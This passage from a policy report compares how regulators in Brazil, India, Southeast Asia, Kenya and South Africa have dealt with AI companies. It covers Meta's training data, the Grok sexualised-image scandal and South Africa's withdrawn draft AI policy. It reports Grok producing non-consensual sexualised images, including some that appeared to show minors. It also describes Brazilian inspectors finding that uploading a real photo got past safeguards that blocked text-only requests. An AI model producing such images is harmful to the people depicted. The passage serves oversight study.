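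M-PESA is a fairly close comparison for general-purpose AI because it also relied on foreign technology. Vodafone's contractors built the software abroad, and the servers were in Germany until 2015. Kenya's central bank never controlled the technology, but it did control the bank that held the money, and it could rely on a Kenyan company that wanted to stay in business.

Payments are also much easier to supervise because the cash in the trust account must equal the electronic money in circulation. Anyone with both figures can tell at once whether something is wrong. An AI model has no such balance to check, and in the faulty-update case there was no mismatched total to reveal the problem.

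Open-weight models are more like seeds, because people who have downloaded a model can copy and share it, as Brazilian farmers did with Argentine soybeans, and withdrawing permission does not recover the copies. Test strips made it easy to prove that a field was GM, even when nobody had authorised the crop. There is no equally cheap and reliable way to tell which model a chatbot uses, particularly after a company has fine-tuned the model. A regulator would have to rely on the deployer's records, as the Indian committee relied on a company's complaint.

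Kenya's letter of no objection to M-PESA works best as a model for regulating companies that deploy AI. A central bank could tell a commercial bank that it has no objection to an AI complaints assistant if the assistant handles only a limited number of complaints a day, staff read a sample of them each week, and the bank reports monthly on errors and on the model's name and version. The commercial bank would need permission to raise the limit. This needs no new law where the central bank already supervises how banks use outside suppliers, and a cautious limit would keep early mistakes small, as M-PESA's transaction limits did.

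However, monthly returns from one bank would not show whether a fault also affected a clinic or a bus company. Safaricom could report on all of M-PESA because it ran the service, whereas each deployer of a model sees only its own use. Regulators would also have less time. The central bank spent about seven months on M-PESA before its launch, and Kenya's biosafety authority may take up to 150 days to review a crop, but a provider can replace a model within that time. The conditions would therefore have to cover how the bank handles a change of model, for instance by testing the new version on old complaints before switching.

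## Existing regulators against general-purpose AI companies

Conditions on a bank or phone company apply to the firm that uses a model. Since 2024, authorities in several middle-income countries have also used existing laws directly against large AI and platform companies. In January 2026, five of them dealt with the same fault in the same chatbot, so their methods are unusually easy to compare.

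### Brazil and Meta's training data

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on what Brazilians had posted publicly on its platforms. The policy took effect on 26 June. That day Idec (2024), the consumer group that had sued over GM soybeans, sent the same complaint to the data protection authority (ANPD), the consumer secretariat and the competition authority. ANPD acted six days later. It ordered Meta to stop the training and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of disobedience, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. (A later note by ANPD (2025) dates the complaint 26 July, which must be a slip because the order came on 2 July.)

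ANPD acted under Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. Meta had relied on its "legitimate interest", a ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people could reasonably expect it to. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, ANPD disagreed because people had shared their posts mainly with family and friends, some of them long before the policy changed, and could not have expected Meta to train a model on them. ANPD's staff also noted that Meta told Europeans about the new policy through emails and app notifications but sent neither to Brazilians, who had to go through eight steps to reach the form for refusing. ANPD could establish all of this without access to the model.

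Meta asked ANPD to lift the order. ANPD refused on 10 July because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence. Meta then switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil while the two sides talked, as NDTV reported. On 30 August, 59 days after the order, ANPD let the training resume under a plan that included advance notice to users and a shorter way to opt out, including for people without a Meta account. The ban on using data from under-18s stayed in force. Users began receiving notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users* (2024).

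The threatened fine probably had little to do with this. Defying the order for all 59 days would have cost Meta about 3 million reais, which is trivial for a company of its size, whereas Facebook had 102 million active users in Brazil. ANPD left open whether legitimate interest can justify AI training at all. It controlled what data Meta could use for future models but not what the current one already contained, and it remained unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the order.

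### One chatbot, four Asian governments

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in ordinary photographs, and it complied, often in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show minors (Dias, 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*).

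India's technology ministry moved first. On 2 January it used the Information Technology Act of 2000 to give X 72 hours to remove the images and report back, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content* (2026). It also told X to carry out a technical audit of Grok. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026) quotes government sources as saying that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Those figures cover the removal of posts and are poor evidence that Grok had stopped making the images. India did not block the service. In February the ministry changed its rules to require online platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of a flag and to label synthetic material (Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown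 for illegal content* (2026)).

Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand technical safeguards, citing Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998, which covers obscene and offensive content online. In its replies, X relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator told Bernama, the national news agency, that this did not address risks from Grok's design, and it blocked the tool on 11 January.

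Indonesia had become the first country to block Grok the day before. Its communications ministry used a 2020 regulation that bars online services from containing or spreading prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. The ministry initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of real Indonesians (Michigan Public (2026)). The Philippines followed on 16 January. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, described the blocks as Southeast Asia's shift from adopting AI rules late to acting early.

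All three blocks ended on the strength of company promises:

- **Philippines, after five days.** xAI contacted the government's cybercrime centre and told it that the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Several agencies, led by the cybercrime centre and the telecoms regulator, carried out a technical assessment first, as Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports.
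- **Malaysia, after 12 days.** The regulator and the communications ministry met X on 21 January, and the regulator lifted the block two days later after what it called "initial assurances" (The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026)). It had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, without explaining what those would involve (Channels Television (2026)).
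- **Indonesia, after 22 days.** X sent the ministry a written commitment, and the ministry called the return conditional (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)). X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. The ministry said it would check these and could block Grok again, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

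### What a block can achieve

Blocking suits a lower-capacity state better than most other penalties. Local internet providers, which the government already regulates, carry out the order, so the government needs no AI specialists and does not have to collect money from a company abroad. The Philippine case suggests that even a fairly short block can prompt an AI company to respond, since xAI approached the authorities itself.

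The effect of the blocks is harder to determine. On 14 January, four days after Indonesia blocked Grok, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. By then, Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, and governments in Europe were also complaining. India and Brazil got the same change without blocking Grok. Beyond that change, the three blocking countries obtained only a set of promises addressed to them.

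X also announced that it would geoblock (switch off by location) the making of images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal. X could separate its users by country at little cost, which weakens the argument that providers build one version of a model for everyone and that poorer countries automatically benefit from European rules. A country with no law against such images could have missed out on this measure.

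The promises also did not settle whether Grok was safe. Reuters journalists asked Grok to alter photos of themselves on 14–16 and 27–28 January, and Dias reports that it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. X had told Brazil's government that a worldwide fix was in place by 20 January. Malaysia and the Philippines had already restored access by the second round of tests. The journalists were elsewhere, and the geoblock may still have blocked such images in those two countries, so the tests do not prove that X broke its promises to them, but they do show why a regulator that accepts a promise needs some way to check it.

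X is registered in Indonesia as a provider of electronic systems, which gave the ministry an advantage that many countries lack. The company had duties under Indonesian law, so the ministry could accuse it of breaking a rule without having to argue about whether the rule applied to it. Registration did not prevent the harm. The arrangement resembles the registration scheme that could give an AI regulator something like a telecoms licence to withdraw.

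Blocking will probably be a weaker threat against providers whose models are part of other services. People mainly used Grok for themselves, so cutting it off for three weeks inconvenienced them but did not stop hospitals from operating. If the same fault had appeared in a model behind a country's bank assistants and triage tools, a block that reached those services would have hurt the patients and customers it was meant to protect, while a block that exempted them would have had far less effect on the provider.

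### Brazil tests Grok itself

Brazil did not block Grok, but its authorities did the most technical work. After the first press reports, ANPD's inspectors tested the free versions of Grok's tools on two websites between 9 and 16 January. According to ANPD's technical note (2026), they first asked Grok to make explicit images of a particular person without supplying a photo. Grok made the images but blurred them, prevented their download and did not remove the blur when asked. The inspectors then uploaded real photographs of a member of their staff, and Grok replaced the person's clothes and put them in a sexualised setting. The inspectors used no images of children.

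The inspectors needed few of the skills that regulators reported lacking in surveys. For this test, they needed a web browser, a willing colleague and the idea of trying the same request in two ways. The comparison showed that the safeguards covered one route to the image but not the other. Such tests can show that a model has a fault but not that it is free of faults, and they work only where inspectors know what to look for, which in this case they had learned from newspapers.

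ANPD's legal argument was also broader than the one it made in the Meta case. It reasoned that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, so making one uses personal data and needs a lawful ground. On this view, the law also protects people who have never used X, because anyone's photo can end up in the tool. ANPD also noted that X's own rules already banned such images and that app stores rated Grok as suitable from age 12.

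Each time a model gains an ability, a regulator that relies on the provider's written assessment may be left with an outdated description of the product. In 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, began inspecting X's use of personal data to train Grok. X reported that its security team considered the general risks minimal, but the protections it described covered only text. By January 2026, Grok could also edit pictures, which X's answers did not cover.

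ANPD suggested acting with other authorities if possible and alone if not. On 20 January it joined the consumer secretariat and the federal prosecutors in a recommendation to X. According to the Brazilian government text, complaints to all three bodies largely matched one another and press reports. X's Brazilian subsidiary replied that it had "no technical or legal means" to intervene in how the platform works, and that the Grok account was like any other user's. It also reported removing 5,300 posts and suspending 730 accounts. That is fewer than one post removed for every 500 sexualised images the campaign group estimated, although not all of those images would have broken X's rules.

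The three authorities repeated their tests and found that the failures persisted. On 11 February, ANPD and the consumer secretariat ordered X to prevent the images in every version of Grok and to document within five business days that its measures worked. The prosecutors demanded monthly reports. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* records that all three kept their own investigations open and could still impose fines or go to court.

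Working together was slower. Acting alone, ANPD had stopped Meta in six days, but 33 days passed between its first tests of Grok and the binding order. Idec compared the January recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". But working together also meant that X could not play one authority off against another, and each authority could demand what its own law allowed.

In August 2026, X's subsidiary X Brasil (2026) again told the electoral courts that only the foreign operators could change Grok. Brazilian courts have rejected similar arguments before. When X defied the Supreme Court in 2024, the court suspended the network nationwide and ordered Starlink, another of Musk's companies, to pay X's fines from its Brazilian accounts.

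### Nigeria, Kenya and the slowness of fines

Two African cases concern technology companies rather than general-purpose models, but they show how existing agencies behave when their authority overlaps. In Nigeria, the competition and consumer authority worked with data protection officials to investigate WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy. The $220 million fine came in July 2024, about three years after the investigation began, and a tribunal upheld it in April 2025. The data protection commission separately fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025. Meta, which had said it might leave the country, told a court in October 2025 that it had settled with the commission. Having two agencies with separate laws gave Nigeria two ways to press Meta, but it also meant the company had to deal with two sets of demands.

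Kenya's agencies hindered each other in dealing with Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that paid people in cryptocurrency to have their irises scanned so that they could later prove they were human. Kenya's data protection office registered the company behind it in April 2023 and asked it in May to stop collecting scans, but could not enforce the request, and the scanning continued. After the project's global launch on 24 July, crowds queued in Nairobi to sign up, and the interior ministry suspended it on 2 August. In May 2025 the High Court ruled the collection unlawful and ordered the company to delete the data under the data protection office's supervision.

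Brazil's case against TikTok shows that the delay in Nigeria was not unusual. According to an ANPD appeal record, the agency's inspection of how TikTok handled children's data began in March 2021. ANPD fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 153.7 million reais in August 2026, and ByteDance could still appeal (CADE Project's *Brazil's Data Protection watchdog fines TikTok* (2026)). The power to order a temporary stop and investigate afterwards has therefore been far more useful than the power to punish. An AI provider would replace a model many times during a five-year case about it.

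### The cases side by side

The delays for Grok run from 29 December 2025, when the campaign group's count of images begins.

| Case | Who acted, and under which law | First formal step | Technical work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Data protection authority; data protection law | Order to stop, 6 days after a complaint | Compared notices and refusal forms in Brazil and Europe | Training resumed after 59 days with clearer notices; minors' data still barred |
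| Grok, India | Technology ministry; Information Technology Act | Notice, 4 days | Told X to audit Grok | X removed posts and accounts; no block |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications regulator; communications act | Notice, 5 days | Assessed X's written replies | 12-day block, lifted on assurances |
| Grok, Indonesia | Communications ministry; 2020 rules for online services | Block, 12 days | Initial check of safeguards | 22-day block, lifted on a written commitment |
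| Grok, Philippines | Technology department, with cybercrime and telecoms agencies | Block, 18 days | Assessment by several agencies | 5-day block, lifted on a promise |
| Grok, Brazil | Data protection, consumer and prosecution authorities; each under its own law | Joint recommendation, 22 days | Own tests, before and after X's changes | Binding orders and monthly reports; no block |
| Meta, Nigeria | Competition and data protection authorities; competition and data laws | Fine, about 3 years after the investigation began | Review of WhatsApp's privacy practices | $220 million fine upheld; separate $32.8 million case settled |
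| Worldcoin, Kenya | Data protection office, then interior ministry | Suspension, 9 days after global launch | Supervised deletion of scans | Court ruled collection unlawful |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because a notice takes a ministry less work than a block and the date from which each delay is counted is partly a matter of choice. In the Grok cases, India and Malaysia were the quickest to send written notices. Brazil was the slowest to issue an order, but it was the only country whose public record describes the tests it ran.

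### Who did not act

Data protection, communications, consumer and competition authorities did nearly all of this work, along with a few ministries. Most of these bodies already cover the whole economy or regulate online services. Their work is therefore weak evidence of what sector regulators can do, and the argument for relying on existing bodies depends mostly on sector regulators.

No health or transport regulator in a middle-income country appears to have publicly taken action over a general-purpose model, either against the provider or against a hospital or operator that used one. This fits the legal mapping, which found almost no rules from such regulators. The lack of cases could also mean that nothing serious has happened in those sectors, though chatbots' medical advice has probably done some harm, given how many people already ask for it.

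Bank supervisors are also missing from the table, but their absence is weaker evidence of inaction because they usually deal with banks in private. A supervisor that had made a bank switch off a faulty AI assistant might never announce it.

### Why these cases look better than the whole

Five of the eight cases concern the same scandal, which was highly visible because Grok posted many of its images in public and journalists closely watch the company behind it. Malaysia's regulator began to act on 3 January and had received only 17 complaints by 22 January, so it is unlikely to have been waiting for complaints to accumulate. Regulators seem to have learned of the problem mostly through publicity.

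Databases of AI incidents do not correct for gaps in press coverage. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Grok blocks, *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026), consists of news articles and a label that an AI system attached. A fault that no newspaper covered would not appear in the monitor.

Counting from news reports could greatly overstate how often regulators act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general-purpose models cause 100 serious faults in a country and ten become public scandals. Regulators act on eight of the scandals and one of the other 90 faults. Someone counting from news reports would conclude that regulators deal with about 80% of faults, when the true figure is 9%. The forty misfiled complaints in the faulty-update case would be among the 90 faults that did not become scandals.

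The cases also cover very little of what overseeing a general-purpose model involves. They are mostly about compelling a foreign company to act, which looked like the hardest task for a middle-income country. The authorities did better at this than might have been expected, since Meta and X both made changes, though neither did everything the authorities wanted. But no authority tested a model before its release, assessed how much of the economy depended on it or decided whether to approve a product built on it. X was in effect deploying its sister company's model, so the cases are a poor guide to supervising an independent bank or clinic that uses a model supplied from abroad. Reports came from the public, politicians and campaigners, and no deployer reported its own incident. Three Brazilian authorities combined their complaints, but every complaint already named Grok, so nobody had to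 work out that separate failures had a common cause.

### Brazil looks before the next scandal

Brazil has since started looking for problems the press has not found. In February 2026 a law completed ANPD's conversion into a regulatory agency with its own budget and final say over its decisions (ANPD). Two decrees in May gave it new duties, and one bans the use of AI to create or alter intimate images of other people. Brazil expanded an existing body's independence and duties without waiting for its general AI bill.

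In August ANPD wrote to 22 services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to check how they protect children, and gave each ten business days to reply (MLex's *Brazil's ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026)). ANPD contacted the providers of general-purpose models directly, before any of those services had caused a scandal like Grok's.

A parallel exercise covers AI apps that can make intimate images. A second document by ANPD (2026) sets out the plan, including a way to find small foreign developers. ANPD asks Apple's and Google's app stores for each developer's name and address, and for the number of times Brazilians downloaded each app between April and July. It then writes to enough developers to cover at least 95% of downloads. If it cannot reach a company by post or email, it issues a public notice. Companies that do not answer risk referral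 to the sanctions unit. A regulator with a small staff could copy most of this if the app stores cooperate.

ANPD planned to finish by November 2026. It asked companies for mainly "yes" or "no" answers with a short justification, a format that lets a small team handle hundreds of replies. But X had given reassuring written answers about Grok, and ANPD found that these were wrong only when its inspectors uploaded a colleague's photograph to the chatbot.

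## National AI plans followed over time

Brazil made its data protection authority more independent and gave it new duties while the general AI bill was still before the legislature. Many governments instead publish a plan listing the bodies they intend to create, then try to create them. A new plan is weak evidence of what those bodies will do, but what happens to it over the next few years is better evidence. South Africa's plan is especially easy to follow because the government published a detailed draft, withdrew it within weeks and has faced questions from MPs about it ever since.

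### What South Africa proposed

South African officials began work on AI policy in 2020 and published a framework in August 2024. In February 2026 Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official in the communications department, told MPs that AI was "not going to be regulated by one entity". *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that he expected several existing regulators to share the work, including the communications regulator ICASA and the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law. *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, also describes a sector-specific model with several regulators.

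The full draft appeared on 10 April, and that description covers only half of it. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) also proposes seven new bodies:

- **National AI Commission:** a standalone office to coordinate policy and monitor progress, which could house some of the others.
- **AI Ethics Board:** to enforce rules on bias, privacy and fairness.
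- **AI Regulatory Authority:** to check compliance, audit AI systems and issue certificates.
- **AI Ombudsperson:** to let people challenge decisions made by AI and obtain redress.
- **AI Insurance Superfund:** to compensate people harmed by AI when it is hard to say who is liable.
- **National AI Safety Institute:** to develop safety science and guidelines with similar institutes abroad.
- **AI-powered monitoring centre:** to track how efficiently the government delivers services.

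The existing regulators would continue to oversee their own fields and meet in a National AI Regulatory Forum coordinated by the communications department. The forum would include ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the central bank, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, the trade department and a state research council. It would not include the medicines regulator, SAHPRA, or any transport regulator, so the regulators that would handle a faulty triage tool or dispatch system would be absent when the others compare cases. The department did plan working groups for transport and other sectors, and guidelines for healthcare.

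Several of the proposed roles overlap. The Ethics Board, the Regulatory Authority, the Human Rights Commission and, for telecoms and broadcasting, ICASA would all deal with bias or unfairness in AI systems. The department also refers once to an "AI Regulatory Council" without explaining whether this is the Regulatory Authority under another name.

The Ethics Board is supposed to enforce rules, but the department suggested setting it up as a non-profit company, which would normally need a law giving it the power to compel anyone. The paragraph on the National AI Commission's legal status refers to "the Board" instead, apparently because someone copied it from the paragraph on the Ethics Board.

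Set against the seven tasks of oversight, the sections of the draft that assign roles leave some surprising gaps:

| Task | Who would do it under the April draft |
|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Nobody named, though the safety institute would write guidelines |
| Assessing society-wide risk | Ethics Board and Regulatory Authority |
| Approving products that contain it | Regulatory Authority, through certificates |
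| Supervising the firms that use it | Existing regulators, plus audits by the Regulatory Authority |
| Receiving incident reports | Nobody named, though the ombudsperson would hear individual complaints |
| Adding reports up across sectors | Nobody named, though the forum could do it |
| Compelling a foreign company to act | Nobody named |

Most of the new bodies' powers would therefore concern uses of AI, which existing regulators already cover in part. No body is clearly responsible for the tasks that give the strongest reason for a new agency, such as collecting incident reports from every sector. The department put off the question of general-purpose models, noting that highly capable "foundation models" (another term for general-purpose models) would need further policy and their own regulatory thresholds. It suggested that if Parliament legislated, the first legal protections should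 apply to applications, where people are most directly affected.

### No money and a year already over

The draft's section on resources lists training, data centres, research grants and support for start-ups, without giving any amounts. It mentions "regulatory systems" once, in a list of equipment. The superfund is modelled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which is funded by a fuel levy and has had serious financial problems for years. The department did not name a similar source of income for the superfund.

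Staffing would be another problem. If the Regulatory Authority, the Ethics Board, the ombudsperson and the safety institute each needed the five-person AI team from the earlier staffing example, together they would need 20 specialists, in a country where more than half of the financial firms using AI say that a lack of talent or skills holds them back. Housing several bodies in one office, as the department suggested, could reduce that number considerably. The department also mentioned "shared audit infrastructure" for existing regulators, which is close to a shared technical unit but gets only a few words in an 86-page document.

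The department's timetable scheduled the final policy for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft appeared. Rules for high-risk uses were due in 2026/27, the year officials would begin designing the new institutions and seeking funding for them. Full implementation would follow in 2027/28. If officials had kept to this schedule, the rules could have taken effect before the Regulatory Authority had any staff, leaving existing regulators to enforce them.

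### Withdrawn over its footnotes

About two weeks after publication, the news outlet News24 found that several journal articles cited in the draft did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. The government's news agency, SAnews, reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The department counted as many as six nonexistent articles and suspended two officials while it investigated.

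South Africa formally withdrew its draft AI policy well after announcing the withdrawal. Cabinet approved it in early June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026)), and the official notice is dated 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026)). The public had until 10 June to comment, so the draft formally remained open for comment throughout the consultation period.

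The false references are embarrassing, but they are little evidence of whether South Africa chose the right institutions, since a plan that relied entirely on existing regulators could have contained them too. Malatsi told MPs that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge (TechCentral, 2026). DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) asked whether the withdrawal was an opportunity.

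The number of people who approved the draft is more worrying. Mashologu told MPs in February that all five of the government's clusters, which are groups of related ministries, had agreed to send the policy to Cabinet. Cabinet then approved it. The department's internal checks missed the problem with the references, and apparently so did everyone else until a journalist looked them up. Each group may have assumed that another had read the document closely.

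### A deadline that keeps moving

In May Malatsi appointed a seven-member expert panel led by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, explains that the panel advises the minister while department officials write the policy. Panel members assess whether the draft's positions are sound, recommend real sources and review the new text. Since the panel can recommend removing whole sections, it could also question the seven new bodies.

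Officials have given several dates for the policy since February:

| Date of statement | What officials expected |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Final policy around October 2026, with regulations and guidelines by 2027/28 |
| May 2026 | New draft at Cabinet by November 2026, public comment in January 2027, final policy by the end of March 2027 |
| September 2026 | New draft ready by March 2027 |
| October 2026 | New draft at Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that |

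Malatsi made the September promise, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). A month later, the timetable was already months behind the one from May, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). The public will not see the new text until Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). If Cabinet does so at the end of March 2027 and the department again allows 60 days, the consultation will close around June 2027, a year after the first one. The final policy would then be at least eight months later than Mashologu hoped in February, even if no objection took time to resolve.

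South Africa's plan may since have changed. In July the government said it would provide guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). The April draft had also promised sector strategies, alongside seven new bodies, so this would be a radical move towards existing regulators only if the government dropped most of those bodies.

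In November the officials rewriting South Africa's AI policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Unlike a policy, an Act could give a public body new legal powers. It would not have to create an agency, because Parliament could use it to require every sector regulator to collect AI incident reports in the same format.

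South Africa will have no formal national framework for AI until the government publishes a revised policy (TechCentral (2026)). Some regulators can still act. The financial authorities surveyed firms' use of AI in late 2024 without waiting for a national policy, and the 2017 rule on automated financial advice still applies. The delay does far more harm to plans for a new body, which cannot carry out inspections until it is set up.

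### India's lighter plan

India published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The electronics and information technology ministry concluded that existing laws could deal with many AI risks and that the country did not need a separate AI law yet. Regulators such as the central bank keep their powers. The guidelines add an AI Governance Group, drawn from ministries and regulators, to set a common direction, and a committee of experts to advise it. An AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025 as a network of universities and research centres, supports the group with testing and research.

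None of the three can fine a company, so India's arrangement is a coordinating body plus something close to a shared technical unit. It is much easier to start than South Africa's because the government can appoint a group or fund a university laboratory without new legislation. However, members of the group still answer to their own ministries. If two members disagree over who should act on a faulty model, the group can discuss the dispute but has no power of its own to settle it.

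The first big test came about two months later, when the technology ministry used a law from 2000 to order X to deal with Grok's sexualised images. This supports the guidelines' main claim that existing law covers many AI harms. But the ministry would have had the same law without the guidelines, so the case provides little evidence about whether the new group or the safety institute makes a difference.

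Finance would be a better test of whether the Governance Group is useful. If it is, it should help turn the central bank committee's recommendations on audits and red-teaming into instructions, and then help other regulators copy them. The number of meetings would not show whether the group had helped, though holding none would suggest it had not.

### New bodies that have not opened

Several other countries have planned new bodies. Rwanda's 2023 policy and Ghana's national strategy both call for a responsible AI office to coordinate the work, but neither office appears to have opened. Kenya launched a five-year AI strategy in March 2025 without setting aside money to carry it out. A bill there would now create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers.

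Kenya's proposal goes further than Rwanda's and Ghana's because its commissioner could punish companies, whereas an office inside a ministry would mostly give advice. It would also take longer to set up. Kenya's payments bill took years to become law, even though the central bank was already supervising the services it covered. In the Worldcoin case, the data protection office could not enforce its own request to stop collecting iris scans. An AI commissioner with a similar budget might have the same problem, whatever powers the law gave it.

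Bangladesh's draft policy for 2026 to 2030 proposes seven bodies, the same number as South Africa's. Countries that can staff one office might struggle to staff seven small ones, which would compete with one another, and with banks and software companies, for the same few specialists.

These cases look like isomorphic mimicry, in which states copy the form of institutions without their function, but that may be too harsh on the newer ones. Rwanda adopted its policy in 2023, and Kenya's bill is from this year. African revenue authorities took just over a year on average to open after their laws passed, even though they took over experienced tax officials. Kenya's AI commissioner can't reasonably be expected to inspect companies before Parliament has passed the bill.

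### Brazil builds on an existing body

Brazil's Senate passed the general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill would make the data protection authority, ANPD, the coordinator of a national system in which sector regulators keep their own powers. ANPD would also oversee uses of AI that no sector regulator covers and, unlike a purely coordinating body, could punish firms itself.

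The main advantage of this arrangement is that most of it works without the bill. ANPD relied on existing data protection law in the Meta and Grok cases. If the bill failed, Brazil would still have an experienced authority with staff who know how to investigate an AI company, whereas South Africa's Regulatory Authority will not exist if that country's redraft fails.

ANPD is also limited because its staff know data protection far better than medicine or transport, and its powers are strongest when a case involves personal data. Only the health regulator could tell it that a clinic's triage tool misses chest pain. Brazil's bill would create a formal route for such reports, but health inspectors would still have to notice the problem and record the name of the model.

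### Europe gets the same choice and a deadline

EU members are a useful comparison because the AI Act gave them all the same deadline, 2 August 2025, to name the authorities that would enforce it. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, so national authorities mainly oversee how AI is used.

Governments chose very different arrangements. Spain set up a separate AI agency in 2023, before the EU AI Act was final. Poland planned a single new Commission for the Development and Safety of AI, with members from existing regulators such as the competition and financial authorities. Ireland spread the work among 15 existing authorities and planned a central office to coordinate them. Germany chose the regulator that already covers telecoms and energy networks for the main role.

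Many countries missed the deadline for naming authorities, including Poland, which planned a new body, and Germany, which planned to extend an existing one, so either approach could lead to delay. These states are richer than Kenya or South Africa, had a binding legal duty, and have plenty of experience setting up regulators. Lateness in a middle-income country is therefore weak evidence that its regulators are unusually bad.

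Spain's experience suggests that a new agency doesn't have to be slow if the government starts early. But Spain also had more money than most middle-income countries and a European law to prepare for. Its agency opened before the main duties applied, so it could build up its staff without a backlog of cases. A lower-capacity state that could not afford an agency could still hire a small team before its rules take effect.

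The EU AI Act requires governments to report regularly to the European Commission on the money and staff their authorities have. Most national AI plans elsewhere have no such requirement. South Africa's government promised to review its policy every three years, but publishing an annual count of AI specialists and filled posts would reveal a staff shortage much sooner.

### What committees leave behind

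Inter-ministry committees are the hardest part of these plans to assess because, unlike laws and new offices, they can exist for years without outsiders knowing how often they meet or whether they have any money. According to TechCentral, South African officials set a July-to-December window for putting a regulators' forum into operation, which at least gives observers a date to check.

Recording attendance would be only a start, since Nigeria's telecoms and banking regulators met and issued joint instructions while the unpaid USSD bill kept growing. A better record would list each case the committee received, who agreed to act on it and whether they did. In the faulty-update example, a useful entry would be something like "three regulators reported failures involving the same model, and the central bank will ask the supplier for the old version". A committee with no budget could still produce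 that entry if its members brought cases and someone had the job of comparing them.

Funding matters more when the members of a regulatory forum disagree about the cause of a failure. Someone has to pay to test the old and new versions of the model, and regulators may not want to pay for a problem that seems to be another's responsibility. Even a small shared budget would help. South Africa's draft gave its regulatory forum several functions, but the section describing the forum included no money to carry them out.

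### Slow administration or the wrong arrangement

South Africa's delays have more to do with weak administration than with its choice of regulators. The government worked on AI for almost six years before publishing the draft, and the false references added about another year. Evidence from Europe supports this, since both countries that used existing authorities and countries that created new ones were late.

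The choice between an existing regulator and a new agency still affects how much harm slow administration does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has an 80% chance of finishing any single step on time. An existing regulator might need two steps to issue guidance on AI, drafting and consultation, and would have a 64% chance of finishing both on time. A new agency might need five steps: Cabinet approval, public consultation, funding, a law and the hiring of staff. It would have a 33% chance of finishing them all on time. The same officials, working equally hard, would look more competent under the first plan because they would be about twice as likely to finish on time.

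The calculation assumes that a delay in one step doesn't make delays in the others more likely. In practice, an election or a budget crisis can hold up all five steps at once, and a determined minister can sometimes push them all through. The calculation also leaves out what each plan would achieve. One regulator could issue guidance on time that changes almost nothing, while an agency set up late could eventually do work that no existing regulator can.

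Observers' judgments of these plans are also biased, because they are more likely to notice a new agency that fails to open than a health regulator that does nothing with the AI duties a plan gave it. The agency misses an opening date, and journalists can ask the minister about it. India's plan may look more successful than Rwanda's partly because it made fewer promises that anyone could check. Only South Africa has had an embarrassing year, although health regulators in both South Africa and India lack an enforceable rule specific to general-purpose AI.

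Governments can reduce this bias by setting deadlines for existing regulators too. A plan could require the health regulator to list the general-purpose models in its approved products by the end of the year, or the road regulator to add a model field to its incident form within six months. Neither task needs a new agency, and MPs could ask about any missed deadlines, which would be more useful than asking when the next draft will be ready.

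## Borrowed and shared expertise

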